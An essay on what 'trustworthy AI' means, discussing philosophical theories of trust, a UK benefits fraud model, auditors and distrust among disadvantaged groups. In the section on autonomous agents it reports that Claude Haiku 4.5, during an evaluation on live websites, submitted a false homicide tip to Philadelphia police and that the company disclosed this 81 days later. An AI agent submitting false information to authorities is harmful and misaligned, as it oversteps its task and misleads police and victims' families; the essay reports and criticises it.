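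The careless version comes from a theory that suits objects much better. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude. A climber who trusts a rope stops thinking about it and concentrates on the next move. People could take this attitude to AI, but the critics think they should not, because software that sorts people into categories can reinforce old prejudices, and someone has to watch for that. An official who trusted the Advances model in this way would not have compared its flags for UK and non-UK nationals.

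Perhaps most people could trust the regulation of AI in Nguyen's sense and get on with their lives. The critics accept this, but point out that people would then be trusting the regulator, which leaves "trustworthy AI" without a meaning of its own.

Another response is that "trustworthy" just means reliable enough to believe. Suppose a cancer specialist is right about 950 patients in 1,000 and a program is right about 990. If they disagree, the program seems more likely to be right. The critics reply that a score doesn't show what kind of mistakes were made. They borrow an example from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who imagined a man called Roger. Roger is nearly always right about which photographs show cubes, but now and then he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Anyone who found this out would wonder whether Roger understood cubes at all, even though his score had not changed. Image-recognition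 programs have made similar mistakes. In a well-known 2014 case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a program labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. The worry applies less to a fraud model, which only estimates one probability, than to a program that chooses among hundreds of diagnoses.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks. An unquestioning attitude at one moment can go with careful checks at another, as when a sensible climber inspects the rope before leaving the ground and then stops thinking about it. Similarly, a claimant could stop worrying about a model that auditors kept testing. Trust can also be defined differently. The definition that most automation researchers borrow, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, need not involve the other party's motives or anyone's inattention. The argument still supports asking people who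 set trustworthy AI as a goal to explain which kind of trust they want, and most of the documents Reinhardt studied would not meet that demand.

### Four verdicts on one model

Definitions may not be enough if people choose them according to deeper beliefs about knowledge and society. *The epistemologies of trust* (Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lack of a settled definition results from four worldviews, which it calls technocratic, relational, critical and pragmatic, and that more technical work would not supply one. The scheme came from discussions among the heads of research institutes at George Washington University rather than from a survey, so it cannot show how many people hold each view. It does help explain how informed people could disagree about the Advances model.

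On the technocratic view, trust depends on measurement. Someone who holds this view would start with the department's fairness assessment. They would count the model's success at finding fraud in its favour and its poor record with older people against it. They would see the gap in the data on race and sex as a serious fault. Their remedy would be to collect the data, retrain the model and measure again.

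In the relational view, trust grows between people, and between people and the systems they deal with. According to the Elliott School's *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026), Joubin sees it as a dynamic between the user and the application that depends on taking part in a process. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) draws a related approach from Ubuntu, an African philosophy that puts relationships at the centre of ethics, and warns that checklists and fairness metrics contain assumptions about trust. The Advances model does badly by this standard, whatever its error rates. A claimant never deals with it, cannot find out whether it flagged her and had no part in designing it. The only relationship she could have is with the employee who reviews her request, whom she may never meet.

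A critic in the third sense sets trust against power, and would probably ask why the department wants to be trusted. The department checks claimants, decides how much to tell them about the checks, and assesses its own model for bias. Non-UK nationals bear more than their share of the delays. If claimants trusted the department more, it could carry on with all this more easily, so a critic might prefer them to stay suspicious and organise, and a better fairness score would do little to change that view.

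The pragmatic worldview centres on what Broniatowski and colleagues call "pedestrian verification", which suggests the ordinary checking people do as they go along. A pragmatist would care less about the model's general standing than about whether employees catch its mistakes, the money arrives on time and the results hold up from month to month. The control group, which lets staff review some requests without knowing why they received them, would count strongly in the model's favour. So might the fact that a wrong flag typically causes a one-day delay.

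The four could agree on some practical steps. For instance, all of them would probably want data on race and sex. But the technocrat wants the data to improve the model, while the critic may want it as evidence for scrapping the model, so they will disagree about what to do once they have it.

### The use of a loose word

Broniatowski and colleagues do not conclude that people should drop the term. *The epistemologies of trust* describes trust as a "boundary object", an idea that several groups share and use although each understands it differently. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer popularized the phrase in 1989 with a study of a natural history museum in California, where scientists, amateur collectors and trappers worked with the same specimens for different purposes and did not need to agree on one. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues make a similar proposal, borrowing the term "boundary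 concept" from work on the history of immunology. They argue that a single definition would be nearly impossible to reach and that a flexible one lets researchers cooperate in the meantime.

A vague term can still be useful. "Trustworthy AI" brought engineers, lawyers, companies and campaigners into the same consultations. If the European Commission had insisted on one theory of trust in 2018, the expert group might never have finished. The legal duties that grew out of the group's guidelines do not depend on which theory is right.

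The reply works less well once somebody has to make a decision. A trapper and a zoologist could both be satisfied with the same specimen, but a claimant who objects to being scored and an official who wants to score her cannot both have their way. Calling the system trustworthy does not settle their disagreement. It may even help the official, because whoever runs the system usually gets to decide what "trustworthy" means. Mehrotra and colleagues warn of "ethics washing", where an organisation completes the required procedures without addressing the reasons for distrust. A loosely defined term is therefore useful for starting work on a standard but unsuitable for certifying a system.

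### Trust as a contract

The other reply is to specify what an AI is trusted to do. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2021) tie trust to a contract, meaning a stated expectation about what a model will do. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is able to keep it, and a person trusts the model with respect to that contract if they believe the model will keep it and accept the risk that it won't. Their trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, so trust caused by a friendly voice or an attractive logo is unwarranted. This is a little stricter than asking whether trust fits what the person has reason to expect. Mehrotra and colleagues classify the paper under justified reliance, which is fair because a contract of this kind requires no goodwill from the machine.

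The contract gets rid of a great deal of confusion. "Is the Advances model trustworthy?" has no answer as it stands. The following versions do, or would if the department published enough, with the idea stretched to cover trust in the department as well as in the model:

| Who trusts | What they trust | The contract | Evidence so far | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official | The model | It finds fraud better than random checks | 2.9 times as effective | Yes |
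| A claimant | The model | A flag means the same for UK and non-UK nationals | Staff refused flagged requests from both groups at about the same rate | Roughly |
| A claimant | The model | Honest UK and non-UK nationals face checks equally often | Staff checked and cleared non-UK nationals more than twice as often | No |
| A taxpayer | The department | The tool saves more than it costs | Direct savings under £5 million; cost not disclosed | Unknown |

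People who had been arguing about whether the model was trustworthy could accept every row, and some would find that they had never disagreed about the facts. The charge of ambiguity is therefore right about how governments and companies mostly use the label. But the ambiguity can be removed, and it would be reasonable to require anyone who publishes a claim of trustworthiness to remove it.

They would still disagree about which contracts the model ought to keep. The second and third rows are both about equal treatment, but they diverge much as Amsterdam's two measures did. The idea of a contract doesn't determine which should matter more, or whether failing either is bad enough to switch the model off.

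They would disagree about the evidence too. Most of the figures come from the department, which has an interest in the result. Mehrotra and colleagues make the same point about companies, which lose money if they advertise their products' weaknesses. An official may think an internal assessment is enough, while a campaigner who has had to fight for documents wants an outside audit. Both know what the contract is, but they differ over how much proof they need that the model has met it.

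People can usually turn a contract down, but a claimant who needs an advance cannot refuse to be scored. Reinhardt cites a liberal principle that social arrangements should be acceptable, or capable of being made acceptable, "to every last individual". For anyone who takes that principle seriously, the department may have had no right to impose the contract, even if it is clear and well tested.

Finally, some people would object to the table's second column. According to the philosophical part of Tropmann-Frick and colleagues' paper, a claimant could rely on the model but not trust it, because a model cannot answer for what it does. On that view, the first three rows should name the officials who chose the model, and the contract should state what they will do for a claimant when the model fails her.

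## The view that only people and institutions can be trusted

When a bank loses a payment, customers complain to the bank and don't expect the cash machine to apologise or pay them back. Many philosophers likewise think that people can rely on an AI system but can trust only the people and institutions behind it. On this view, governments that want responsible AI should hold companies and public bodies to account, and they needn't persuade everyone to trust the AI itself.

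### Machines without motives

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the usual argument in three steps, although they reject it:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or keeps to moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
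3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

If the argument works, asking whether an AI system is trustworthy is what philosophers call a category mistake, like asking what colour the number seven is. The argument therefore doesn't imply that AI is untrustworthy in the way a con man is.

The first step goes back to Baier's contrast between betrayal and mere disappointment. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) traces the view from Baier through Hardin to Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that trusting "is not an attitude that we can adopt toward machinery". On this account, someone who crosses a bridge trusts the people who built and maintain it. Freiman also describes a milder version, in which people do trust the bridge itself but, on closer inspection, always trust other people too.

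Metzinger, one of the European expert group's 52 members, made the best-known version of this argument in an essay as the Commission presented the guidelines in 2019. He called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" and wrote, in a passage reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)." He thought the label served to develop future markets and the ethical debate was decoration for an investment strategy. He was not proud of the guidelines, but he still considered them the best in the world on the subject.

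Freiman sensibly separates the charge that the label is marketing from the charge that it is nonsense, since a company could use a meaningful label cynically. Metzinger also had a more practical worry, that good, robust AI would let an untrustworthy government or company behave badly more effectively. If the Advances model found fraud perfectly and a future government used it to harass claimants, no test of the model would reveal the problem.

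Mark Ryan made the fullest version of the argument in 2020. As Pedeferri (2021) explains in *In AI We Trust*, Ryan starts with what most theories of trust share: the trustor is confident in the trustee, thinks it competent, is vulnerable to what it does and may feel betrayed if it fails. The theories differ over why the trustor expects the trustee to do what it is trusted to do.

| Account of trust | Why the trustor expects the trustee to come through | Ryan's verdict on AI |
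|---|---|---|
| Rational | Its record makes success likely, whatever its motives | AI can qualify, but this is only reliance |
| Affective | It feels goodwill towards the trustor | AI cannot feel goodwill |
| Normative | It has a moral commitment to the trustor | AI cannot bear moral responsibility |

Ryan argues that the rational account describes only reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and plan around it, but they would be unwise to trust him. Trust can also exist without a good track record. Two countries that have only ever fought each other have no history of kept promises, yet they may have to trust each other to make peace.

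The employer example shows why motives matter between people. It is less helpful for thinking about machines, because the problem with the employer is his bad motives, and on Ryan's view an AI system has no motives. Someone who depends on a well-tested program does not have to worry that the program secretly holds them in contempt.

### Institutions have no feelings either

Freiman cites Braun, Bleher and Hummel, critics of the "only people" view, who point out that people trust institutions, guide dogs and artificial limbs. Supporters of the view want to allow trust in institutions, but a government department cannot feel goodwill any more than a computer can. If trust required goodwill, the view would rule out trust in institutions as well as in AI.

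A claimant who trusts the Department for Work and Pensions to pay on time probably couldn't name anyone who works there, and her trust may survive a complete change of staff. If defenders of this view say that trusting a department just means trusting its staff, her case counts against them.

A better answer is that an institution can be answerable. The department can explain a decision, reverse it and pay compensation, and a court can order it to do so if it refuses. The model can do none of this, and although a chatbot can write an apology, it gives nothing up by apologising. Answerability is also easier to check than goodwill, because outsiders can look for an appeals process but can't observe officials' motives. Basing the view on answerability makes it much stronger and explains why people and institutions belong in the same category.

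According to Freiman, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2018 that trust is possible only between peers, and that people and AI are not peers. She also rejects the excuse that machine learning is too complex for anyone to trace responsibility. Car makers are held responsible for accidents caused by their vehicles, including self-driving ones, and Bryson would treat software companies the same way.

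Freiman warns that people who trust an AI system may start to treat it as the responsible party, so that the people who designed, bought, audited and ran it escape scrutiny. An official could tell a claimant that "the algorithm decided" without further explanation. This is plausible, but Freiman offers no data to support it, and a determined official could use the same excuse if everyone called the system "reliable" instead of "trustworthy". Freiman also doubts that policymakers will ever give up the phrase "trustworthy AI", because it is already so widely used.

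### Whether reliability is enough

People who can't trust a machine still have to decide how much to rely on it. In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue that communicating reliability is enough. They consider it unethical to develop "morally trustworthy" AI, because that encourages trust in something that cannot be trustworthy. They also consider it unnecessary, because people need calibration, which means relying on a system as much as its performance justifies and no more.

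One of their suggestions is to show decision-makers a reliability score such as F1, a standard measure of how well a program picks things out. It combines precision $P$, the share of flagged cases that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of all the true cases that the program finds:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a fraud model flags 100 requests and 80 are fraudulent, so its precision is $P=0.8$. If there were 200 fraudulent requests in total, the model found only 40% of them, so its recall is $R=0.4$ and $F_1$ is about 0.53. An official who saw that score would know not to treat an unflagged request as safe. Dorsch and Deroy cite experiments suggesting that such scores improve calibration. They would also like systems to have something like metacognition, the ability to judge the quality of their own information and act accordingly. A system with this ability might pass a doubtful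 case to a person.

The main appeal of this view is that it doesn't require a machine to have qualities it can't have. But it is designed for the person who decides how much to rely on the machine. A claimant doesn't decide how much to rely on the Advances model, and neither do the employees who review her request, since they never see the risk score.

A single score can also mask differences between groups. An overall F1 score for the Advances model would not show that its flags were less accurate for older people. The department could publish a score for each group, but someone would still have to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap to tolerate.

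Zanotti and colleagues think that this is why people need a notion of trustworthy AI. They start with what the term is for, rather than with a theory of trust. Only one of the seven European requirements, technical robustness and safety, is mainly about performance. Their example is programs that detect skin cancer, which often match or beat specialists in tests, though some do significantly worse on dark skin. Doctors often can't reconstruct how a program reached its answer, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a wrong one. Calling such a program "reliable" leaves out most of this.

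They propose that trust in AI and trust in people are separate notions with a common core. Both require reliability and something more, and both offer some assurance to people at risk. Someone climbing a rickety ladder needs the colleague holding it to be competent, but also takes comfort from the colleague's moral obligation not to let go on purpose. With AI, the comfort comes from fairness, transparency, human oversight and respect for people's autonomy. Since none of these requires the machine to have goodwill, the first step of the category-mistake argument would apply only to trust in people.

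This does justify using the phrase. But the colleague is to blame for letting go on purpose, whereas if a fair and transparent model wrongs someone, the blame falls on whoever built it or chose to use it. The extra assurance consists largely of things that people did, and Ryan could accept nearly all of it and call it reliable AI with responsible makers.

Zanotti and colleagues object that building moral demands into "reliance" would turn ethics into an engineering specification and let people off too easily. Freiman fears the same result from the word "trust". Each side thinks the other's vocabulary will help people escape responsibility, but neither has shown that it does. It seems more important that a named person or institution must answer for each system.

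Everyday speech doesn't settle whether only people and institutions can be trusted. Viehoff (2023) observes that people say they trust Google Maps, or don't trust a robot vacuum cleaner to clean the flat properly. But people also say they "rely on" their doctors, as Zanotti and colleagues admit. The philosopher Jonathan Tallant takes a position between the two sides in his 2019 paper, *You Can Trust the Ladder, But You Shouldn't*. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) offers some psychological support for the idea that people do more than rely on AI, because it links trust in AI to morality as well as performance.

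*On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) offers what may be the best compromise. It extends the word "trust" to machines by analogy, but treats trustworthiness as a property of a whole network in which people still play a fundamental part. On this view, nobody could certify the Advances model by itself. An inspector would also have to look at the employees who review its flags and the managers who can switch it off.

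### When the machine acts on its own

Most of these arguments are about systems that score, sort or advise. Ryan wrote about AI built for limited tasks, while Zanotti and colleagues left out machines with intentions and consciousness because they considered them conjecture. Companies now also run AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves by browsing websites, sending messages and filling in forms.

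On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police later found the false tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

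The case makes the "only people" view harder to apply, because no one can point to a person who did what a human hoaxer does. Freiman quotes the philosopher Joseph Pitt's slogan, "technology is humanity at work", but no person chose this website or decided to send a tip. In Pennsylvania it is an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when you know you have none. The model is not a person, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip at the time.

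But people can be responsible for things they didn't intend. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite, and an employer for an employee's carelessness. Someone at Anthropic decided to let a model invent tasks and perform them on live websites, and could have stopped it from submitting forms. Ryan holds that greater autonomy in a machine does not blur the responsibility of those who design, deploy and use it. That seems right as a moral claim, but holding those people responsible in practice requires records of what agents do and rules about who pays when they go wrong.

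Zanotti and colleagues argued that AI should have its own notion of trust, though lifts and thermostats don't, because it works with an unusual degree of autonomy and often opaquely. AI agents support this argument, since that description is truer of them than of a fraud model. But Zanotti and colleagues wanted ethical limits on the system's behaviour to provide the assurance, and limits are harder to set for a system that chooses its own tasks.

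Reliability scores have a similar difficulty. An F1 score can only be calculated for a defined task with right and wrong answers. A developer could test whether a model sends false tips to the police, but only if someone had already thought of that possibility.

None of this gives the machine goodwill or makes it accountable. Pedeferri suggests reading Ryan's conclusion as "not yet", since developers might one day build a conscious AI, but grants that consciousness wouldn't necessarily make it a moral agent. Even a machine that cared about people couldn't be accountable to them as a company can unless it had something to lose.

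### Who answered for the false tip

The false tip could have wasted investigators' time, raised a family's hopes or cast suspicion on someone innocent. These people had not chosen to use Claude and did not know about the test. It is more useful to ask whether anyone gave them an explanation, a way to object and a remedy than to ask whether they trusted the model.

Anthropic's explanation came late. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the model sent the tip. Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this kind of behaviour without naming the organisations involved. It also notified the other government agencies affected and briefed the White House. *AI Agent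 Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met the company's representatives. The police hadn't noticed the tip, so Anthropic deserves some credit for telling them.

Nobody outside the company could object to the test beforehand. The police objected publicly afterwards, saying that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

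Anthropic said it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. These are real changes, but the company chose them itself. It also judged that the incidents in its report had "minimal real-world impact". That may well be accurate for a tip that went to spam, but a victim's family might have wanted a say in that judgment.

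Anthropic was therefore fairly answerable to the police but much less so to the families, and it was answerable mostly by choice. Another company could have kept quiet. If institutions are to bear responsibility, some of them need the power to make others explain themselves.

### Deserving trust before asking for it

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for many years that "more trust" is a poor goal. In a 2013 talk, *What we don't understand about trust*, she mentioned the investors who trusted Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous fraud. They should have trusted less, or at least chosen better whom to trust. O'Neill thinks people should trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy. An organisation can't make others trust it, but it can be competent, honest and reliable, and give people evidence they can assess.

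She thinks one good way to give evidence is to make oneself vulnerable to the other party, as a shop does when it promises to take back anything the customer doesn't like. An AI company could do something similar by agreeing to pay for any harm its agents cause. A police officer who knew nothing about language models could then see that the company had something at stake.

O'Neill's argument supports the conclusion that responsible AI doesn't need everyone's trust. A department that aims to be trusted may be tempted to spend its money on publicity instead of fixing the delays for non-UK nationals, which it has to do to deserve trust. Claimants can go on distrusting the department in the meantime without preventing it from fixing them.

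Bran Knowles and John Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that research on trust in AI has concentrated on users who knowingly deal with a particular system. Most people affected by AI are not in that position, and they could not assess every system they encounter even if they knew about it. Knowles and Richards trace public distrust to weak regulation. They want a regulatory system that visibly works, with rules, resources to enforce them and documents that outside auditors can check. They consider a company's internal paperwork necessary but not sufficient.

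This suits the Philadelphia case well, since the families could never have studied Claude Haiku 4.5 but might take comfort from a regulator who had. The weak point is the word "visibly", because regulators can look busy without achieving much. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*, O'Neill herself compared constant checking to pulling up plants to see how the roots are growing, and complained that targets and performance indicators push professionals to satisfy the inspector instead of the public.

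Like Ryan's sexist employer, a company that behaves well only because regulators might fine it is reliable but not trustworthy. That may be enough for a claimant who mainly wants her money on time, but enforcement can never lapse, because the company has no other reason to behave well.

### Institutions that people don't trust

The most serious objection to this view is that people also disagree about which institutions to trust, so relying on a regulator instead of the machine may only shift the disagreement to the regulator.

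Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from March and April 2025. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure was 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia, but only 39% in Great Britain and 31% in the United States, the lowest of all.

People don't agree on a foreign regulator either. The same report includes a Pew Research Center survey that asked people in 25 countries in spring 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Even inside the EU, Germans and the Dutch were among the most trusting of it, and Greeks and Italians among the least. These differences matter because AI products cross borders. Someone in Brazil who uses an American chatbot depends partly on American authorities, whether or not she trusts them.

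These survey figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively", while Ipsos found at about the same time that 31% trusted it to do so "responsibly". The difference in wording may account for some of the gap. High trust is also poor evidence of good regulation. Singaporeans' high trust may reflect an excellent regulator, or a reluctance to criticise the government to a pollster.

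Quite a few Americans apparently want the government to regulate AI more, even though they doubt it will regulate well. In another American survey in the report, 41% of people worried that federal rules on AI would not go far enough, while 27% worried that they would go too far.

The objection seriously weakens the hope that good institutions will lead everyone to trust AI. Knowles and Richards may be right that visible enforcement would raise public trust, but that trust starts from 31% in the United States, and some people would never trust AI.

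Disagreement about what deserves trust is less of a problem for the claim that AI needs answerable institutions. Courts and appeals exist largely for people who don't trust the first decision. A claimant who thinks the UK's Department for Work and Pensions is prejudiced can still appeal to an independent tribunal and win without changing her opinion of the department. But she needs some confidence that appealing is worth the trouble and won't make things worse. People with the least confidence in institutions are therefore likely to benefit least from a right to complain, and they may also be the people those institutions have treated worst.

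### Who would trust the auditors?

Outside auditors are one way to check a company without relying on its word. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement sets deadlines for voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

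The companies will choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that Laux and colleagues criticised in the European proposal. People who distrust the American government, including many Americans, are unlikely to find its involvement reassuring.

Financial auditing has already faced this problem. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001. The next year Congress barred auditors of public companies from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect those auditors, though the board itself also needs oversight.

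This chain of checks can end with several bodies that have different interests and can expose each other's errors or dishonesty, such as courts, journalists, rival auditors and campaign groups. It doesn't need a single body that everyone trusts, and none exists. But these bodies need to see what the auditors find. The Philadelphia police may care more about whether they can read an audit of how Anthropic tests its agents than about which firm carried it out.

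## The view that some people are right to distrust AI

In 2021, Knowles and Richards called for regulation that the public could see working. Their later paper with two new co-authors, *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* (Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues, 2023), observes that new rules for AI are little comfort to people who have mostly experienced the law as working against them. It argues that such people can be right to distrust an AI system even if it meets every official requirement.

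Many supporters of trustworthy AI assume that its principles are already settled for all cultures. In a conference talk in July, Wilson (2026), of the University of Auckland, said this assumption implies that developers needn't ask the communities they affect what would make AI trustworthy to them, and that anyone who still doubts a compliant system is irrational. Wilson criticises both conclusions.

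### The same odds, a different bet

The argument starts from Baier's idea that trusting means accepting vulnerability. Anyone who trusts a system takes a risk in the hope of a reward, which is partly what the system provides and partly what the person learns about whether to trust it again. Someone who would miss a rent payment if the system went wrong has reason to want stronger evidence before trying it than someone with savings, who could cover the loss and learn from it.

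Knowles and colleagues use no mathematics, but a simple bet makes the point precise. Suppose a person gains $G$ if a system treats her well and loses $L$ if it treats her badly, while avoiding it costs her nothing. If $p$ is the chance that it treats her well, trusting it pays on average when $pG>(1-p)L$, or

$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

Someone whose loss would be as large as her gain should trust the system only if $p$ is above 50%, while someone whose loss would be nine times her gain should trust it only if $p$ is above 90%. If the evidence puts $p$ at 80% for everyone, the first person should trust the system and the second should not, even though they agree on every fact about it and neither has made a mistake.

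Knowles and colleagues think a person's general readiness to trust depends on circumstances, though other researchers have often treated it as a stable personality trait. They call this part of trust "conative", meaning that it concerns what a person is disposed to do as well as what she believes. A man who loses his job and his savings may reasonably become more wary of an AI model even though the model has not changed.

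Other people's experience counts too. If a benefits office has treated someone's family harshly, she has reason to expect that a program that makes the office more efficient will also make its harsh treatment more efficient. "Intersectional" in the paper's title is the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's term for what happens to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. The American stereotype of the "welfare queen", for example, combines prejudices about race, sex and poverty. A bias test that checks race and sex separately could miss a harm that falls mainly on Black women.

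The argument shows how distrust could be reasonable, but not how common such distrust is. Knowles and colleagues call their account speculative and ask for research on whether people who have suffered these harms distrust AI more. The pattern doesn't hold when countries are compared, since surveys find more trust in AI in poorer ones.

### Whose view the standards record

If people with more to lose need more evidence, it matters who decides how much is enough. Knowles and colleagues say that expert groups like the European Commission's have a "view-from-the-top", from which AI's benefits look clear and its harms abstract. Research has also focused on people with a motive to trust AI, such as companies that want to use it and politicians who hope it will bring growth. A standard written from this perspective will tend to require only as much evidence as satisfies the people with the most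 to gain.

The European experts could reply that they based their standard on rights, which protect people with little power, and that they told developers to involve the people affected. Knowles and colleagues see that instruction as a promising opening. They complain that accountability usually means one group of experts reporting to another.

Knowles and colleagues also make a more controversial claim, which they take from the sociologist Herbert Gans. In 1994 Gans listed ways other people benefit from the existence of an "undeserving" poor. Politicians can blame them for social problems, employers can use them to keep wages down, and social workers and prison guards have jobs because of them. Knowles and colleagues argue that AI now helps create a "digital underclass" with similar uses. When a supposedly objective program picks out the undeserving, everyone else can feel that the system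 is fair.

This could explain why a harmful system survives even though nobody meant any harm. But the fact that somebody benefits from a system doesn't show that the benefit keeps it going. Amsterdam's officials had good reason to want a fraud detector that looked objective, but they dropped theirs, Smart Check, when it performed badly.

### Care, openness and humility

Knowles and colleagues keep three familiar principles but give each a new aim:

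| Principle | Usual aim | New aim |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Show that the system followed agreed rules | Stewardship and care: look after the people at risk and answer to them |
| Transparency | Disclose what the developers did | Openness and vulnerability: admit what they don't know, and let the public reject the system |
| Fairness | Reduce statistical differences between groups | Humility and empowerment: doubt that a program can tell who deserves help, and use it to find people who need help |

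Developers would start with a problem as the most vulnerable people experience it, listen to them, work with them until it was solved, and assess the result with them before and after launch. Knowles and colleagues admit that this is expensive and suggest that several projects could share a panel of advisers. They also warn that including people can harm them. Doctors included Black men in the Tuskegee syphilis study as subjects but gave them no say over it.

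The new aim for fairness is the most radical. Knowles and colleagues think that sorting people into deserving and undeserving is biased from the start, however well a program does it. That is a good objection to a model that scores people's character, but a weaker one to a fraud check, which is supposed to establish whether a claim is true. Honest claimants also have no interest in paying for false claims. The idea of empowerment seems easier to accept. A department that can search its records for people who claim too much could also search for people who claim less than they are owed.

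### Informed refusal

The idea of a right to reject a system draws on the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's work. Before a medical study, researchers explain what it involves and ask for the patient's "informed consent". In *Informed Refusal*, Benjamin (2016) points out that this phrase ties giving information to getting a yes. "Informed refusal" starts by expecting that people who understand a proposal may well decline it. Institutions would therefore have to learn about people's objections long before recruiting anyone.

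One of Benjamin's cases is Sethe Hart, a grandmother raising a 15-year-old girl with sickle cell disease in the United States. Hart repeatedly refused the studies that staff at the girl's clinic proposed. When a specialist recommended an inhaler, Hart asked many questions and then decided that the girl would exercise every day instead. She predicted that the clinic would credit the inhaler for any improvement.

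Staff talked about "trust" and "patient compliance", as though the problem lay in the family. Benjamin traces Hart's refusals to what she had seen, including other children who looked run down after clinical procedures. This makes Hart's distrust understandable, but it doesn't show that she was right about the inhaler. Refusing a useful medicine could have hurt the girl. Benjamin warns against treating resistance as good in itself.

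Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council about Smart Check, heard a clear no and carried on. This was consultation without any right to refuse.

### The test applied to benefit fraud

Knowles and colleagues propose a test. For the most disadvantaged people in a society, the rewards of trusting AI must exceed the risks.

Their own example of benefit-fraud detection is SyRI, a Dutch system that searched many government databases for people who might be committing fraud and targeted deprived neighbourhoods. SyRI easily fails the test because an honest resident of one of these neighbourhoods gained almost nothing from the search but ran a risk of investigation that someone with the same habits in a richer area did not.

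Britain's Advances model is a harder case. Honest claimants no longer have to attend an appointment first unless the model flags them, which helps people who need money quickly. Those it flags typically wait an extra day. Most honest claimants are probably better off than under the old system. Even non-UK nationals may be, although they run more than twice the risk of a needless check.

The result depends on which alternative the model is compared with, and Knowles and colleagues do not say which should count. If DWP could pay everyone at once and check a random sample afterwards, an honest claimant might prefer that to the model, while a taxpayer might not. "The most disadvantaged" is also vague. An average over all poor claimants would hide a claimant with no food in the house, for whom a day's delay is serious.

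The word "trusting" is also a problem because the model scores a claimant whether or not she trusts it, so she can't avoid its risks by withholding her trust. It would be better to ask whether being subject to the system leaves her better off. If it does, the department has met an important duty to her, but she still has no duty to trust it.

### Trust in African languages and surveys

People may also mean different things by trust. Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, describe an account from African philosophy in which trust is mutual. The trustor expects goodwill, the trustee shows a willingness to do what is expected, and both become vulnerable. The trustor doesn't need proof that the trustee can succeed, as long as she believes the trustee has her interests at heart and will try. On this account, a claimant would care most about how the department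 had treated her.

They add that the word "trust" doesn't translate neatly. They say the Yoruba word *gbekele* means dependability and the Tswana word *tshepa* means an expectation that others will behave responsibly. However, ICTworks' *What is Responsible AI vs. Trustworthy AI for Africans?* (2025), an extract from a book on African views of trustworthy AI, translates the Yoruba word as "dependence" and the Tswana one as "confidence in someone". English speakers use "trust" for all of these meanings, so the translations are weak evidence of a different concept.

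Amugongo and colleagues surveyed 157 people who had grown up in 25 African countries and who worked with AI or had studied it. Many described trust as a relationship. One called it "reciprocity, a two-way relation", and another wrote that people "mistrust those who seem deaf to our concerns". Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that nobody succeeds in life alone. They trusted AI less for jobs that involve personal data, such as policing, banking and government decisions.

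They were much less united when the survey asked whether people have a right to live as they like without considering how their communities might judge them. In Namibia 55% agreed, as did 53% in South Africa, while 83% in Zambia and 60% in Ethiopia disagreed. Some of these national groups were tiny, but the split is a reason to avoid talking about "the African view". Caroline Khene, a reader of the ICTworks extract, also objected to its generalisations, writing that "Africa is a continent, not one country!"

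Among respondents living in Africa, 76 of 111 trusted AI used by a local doctor or national hospital, compared with only 16 of 46 working elsewhere. Amugongo and colleagues suggest that Africans abroad may know more about racial discrimination in medicine. If so, the result supports the idea that distrust depends on circumstances. But people who emigrate differ from those who stay in many other ways. Respondents with more education also saw more reason to fear AI, so distrust isn't limited to people with little to fall back on.

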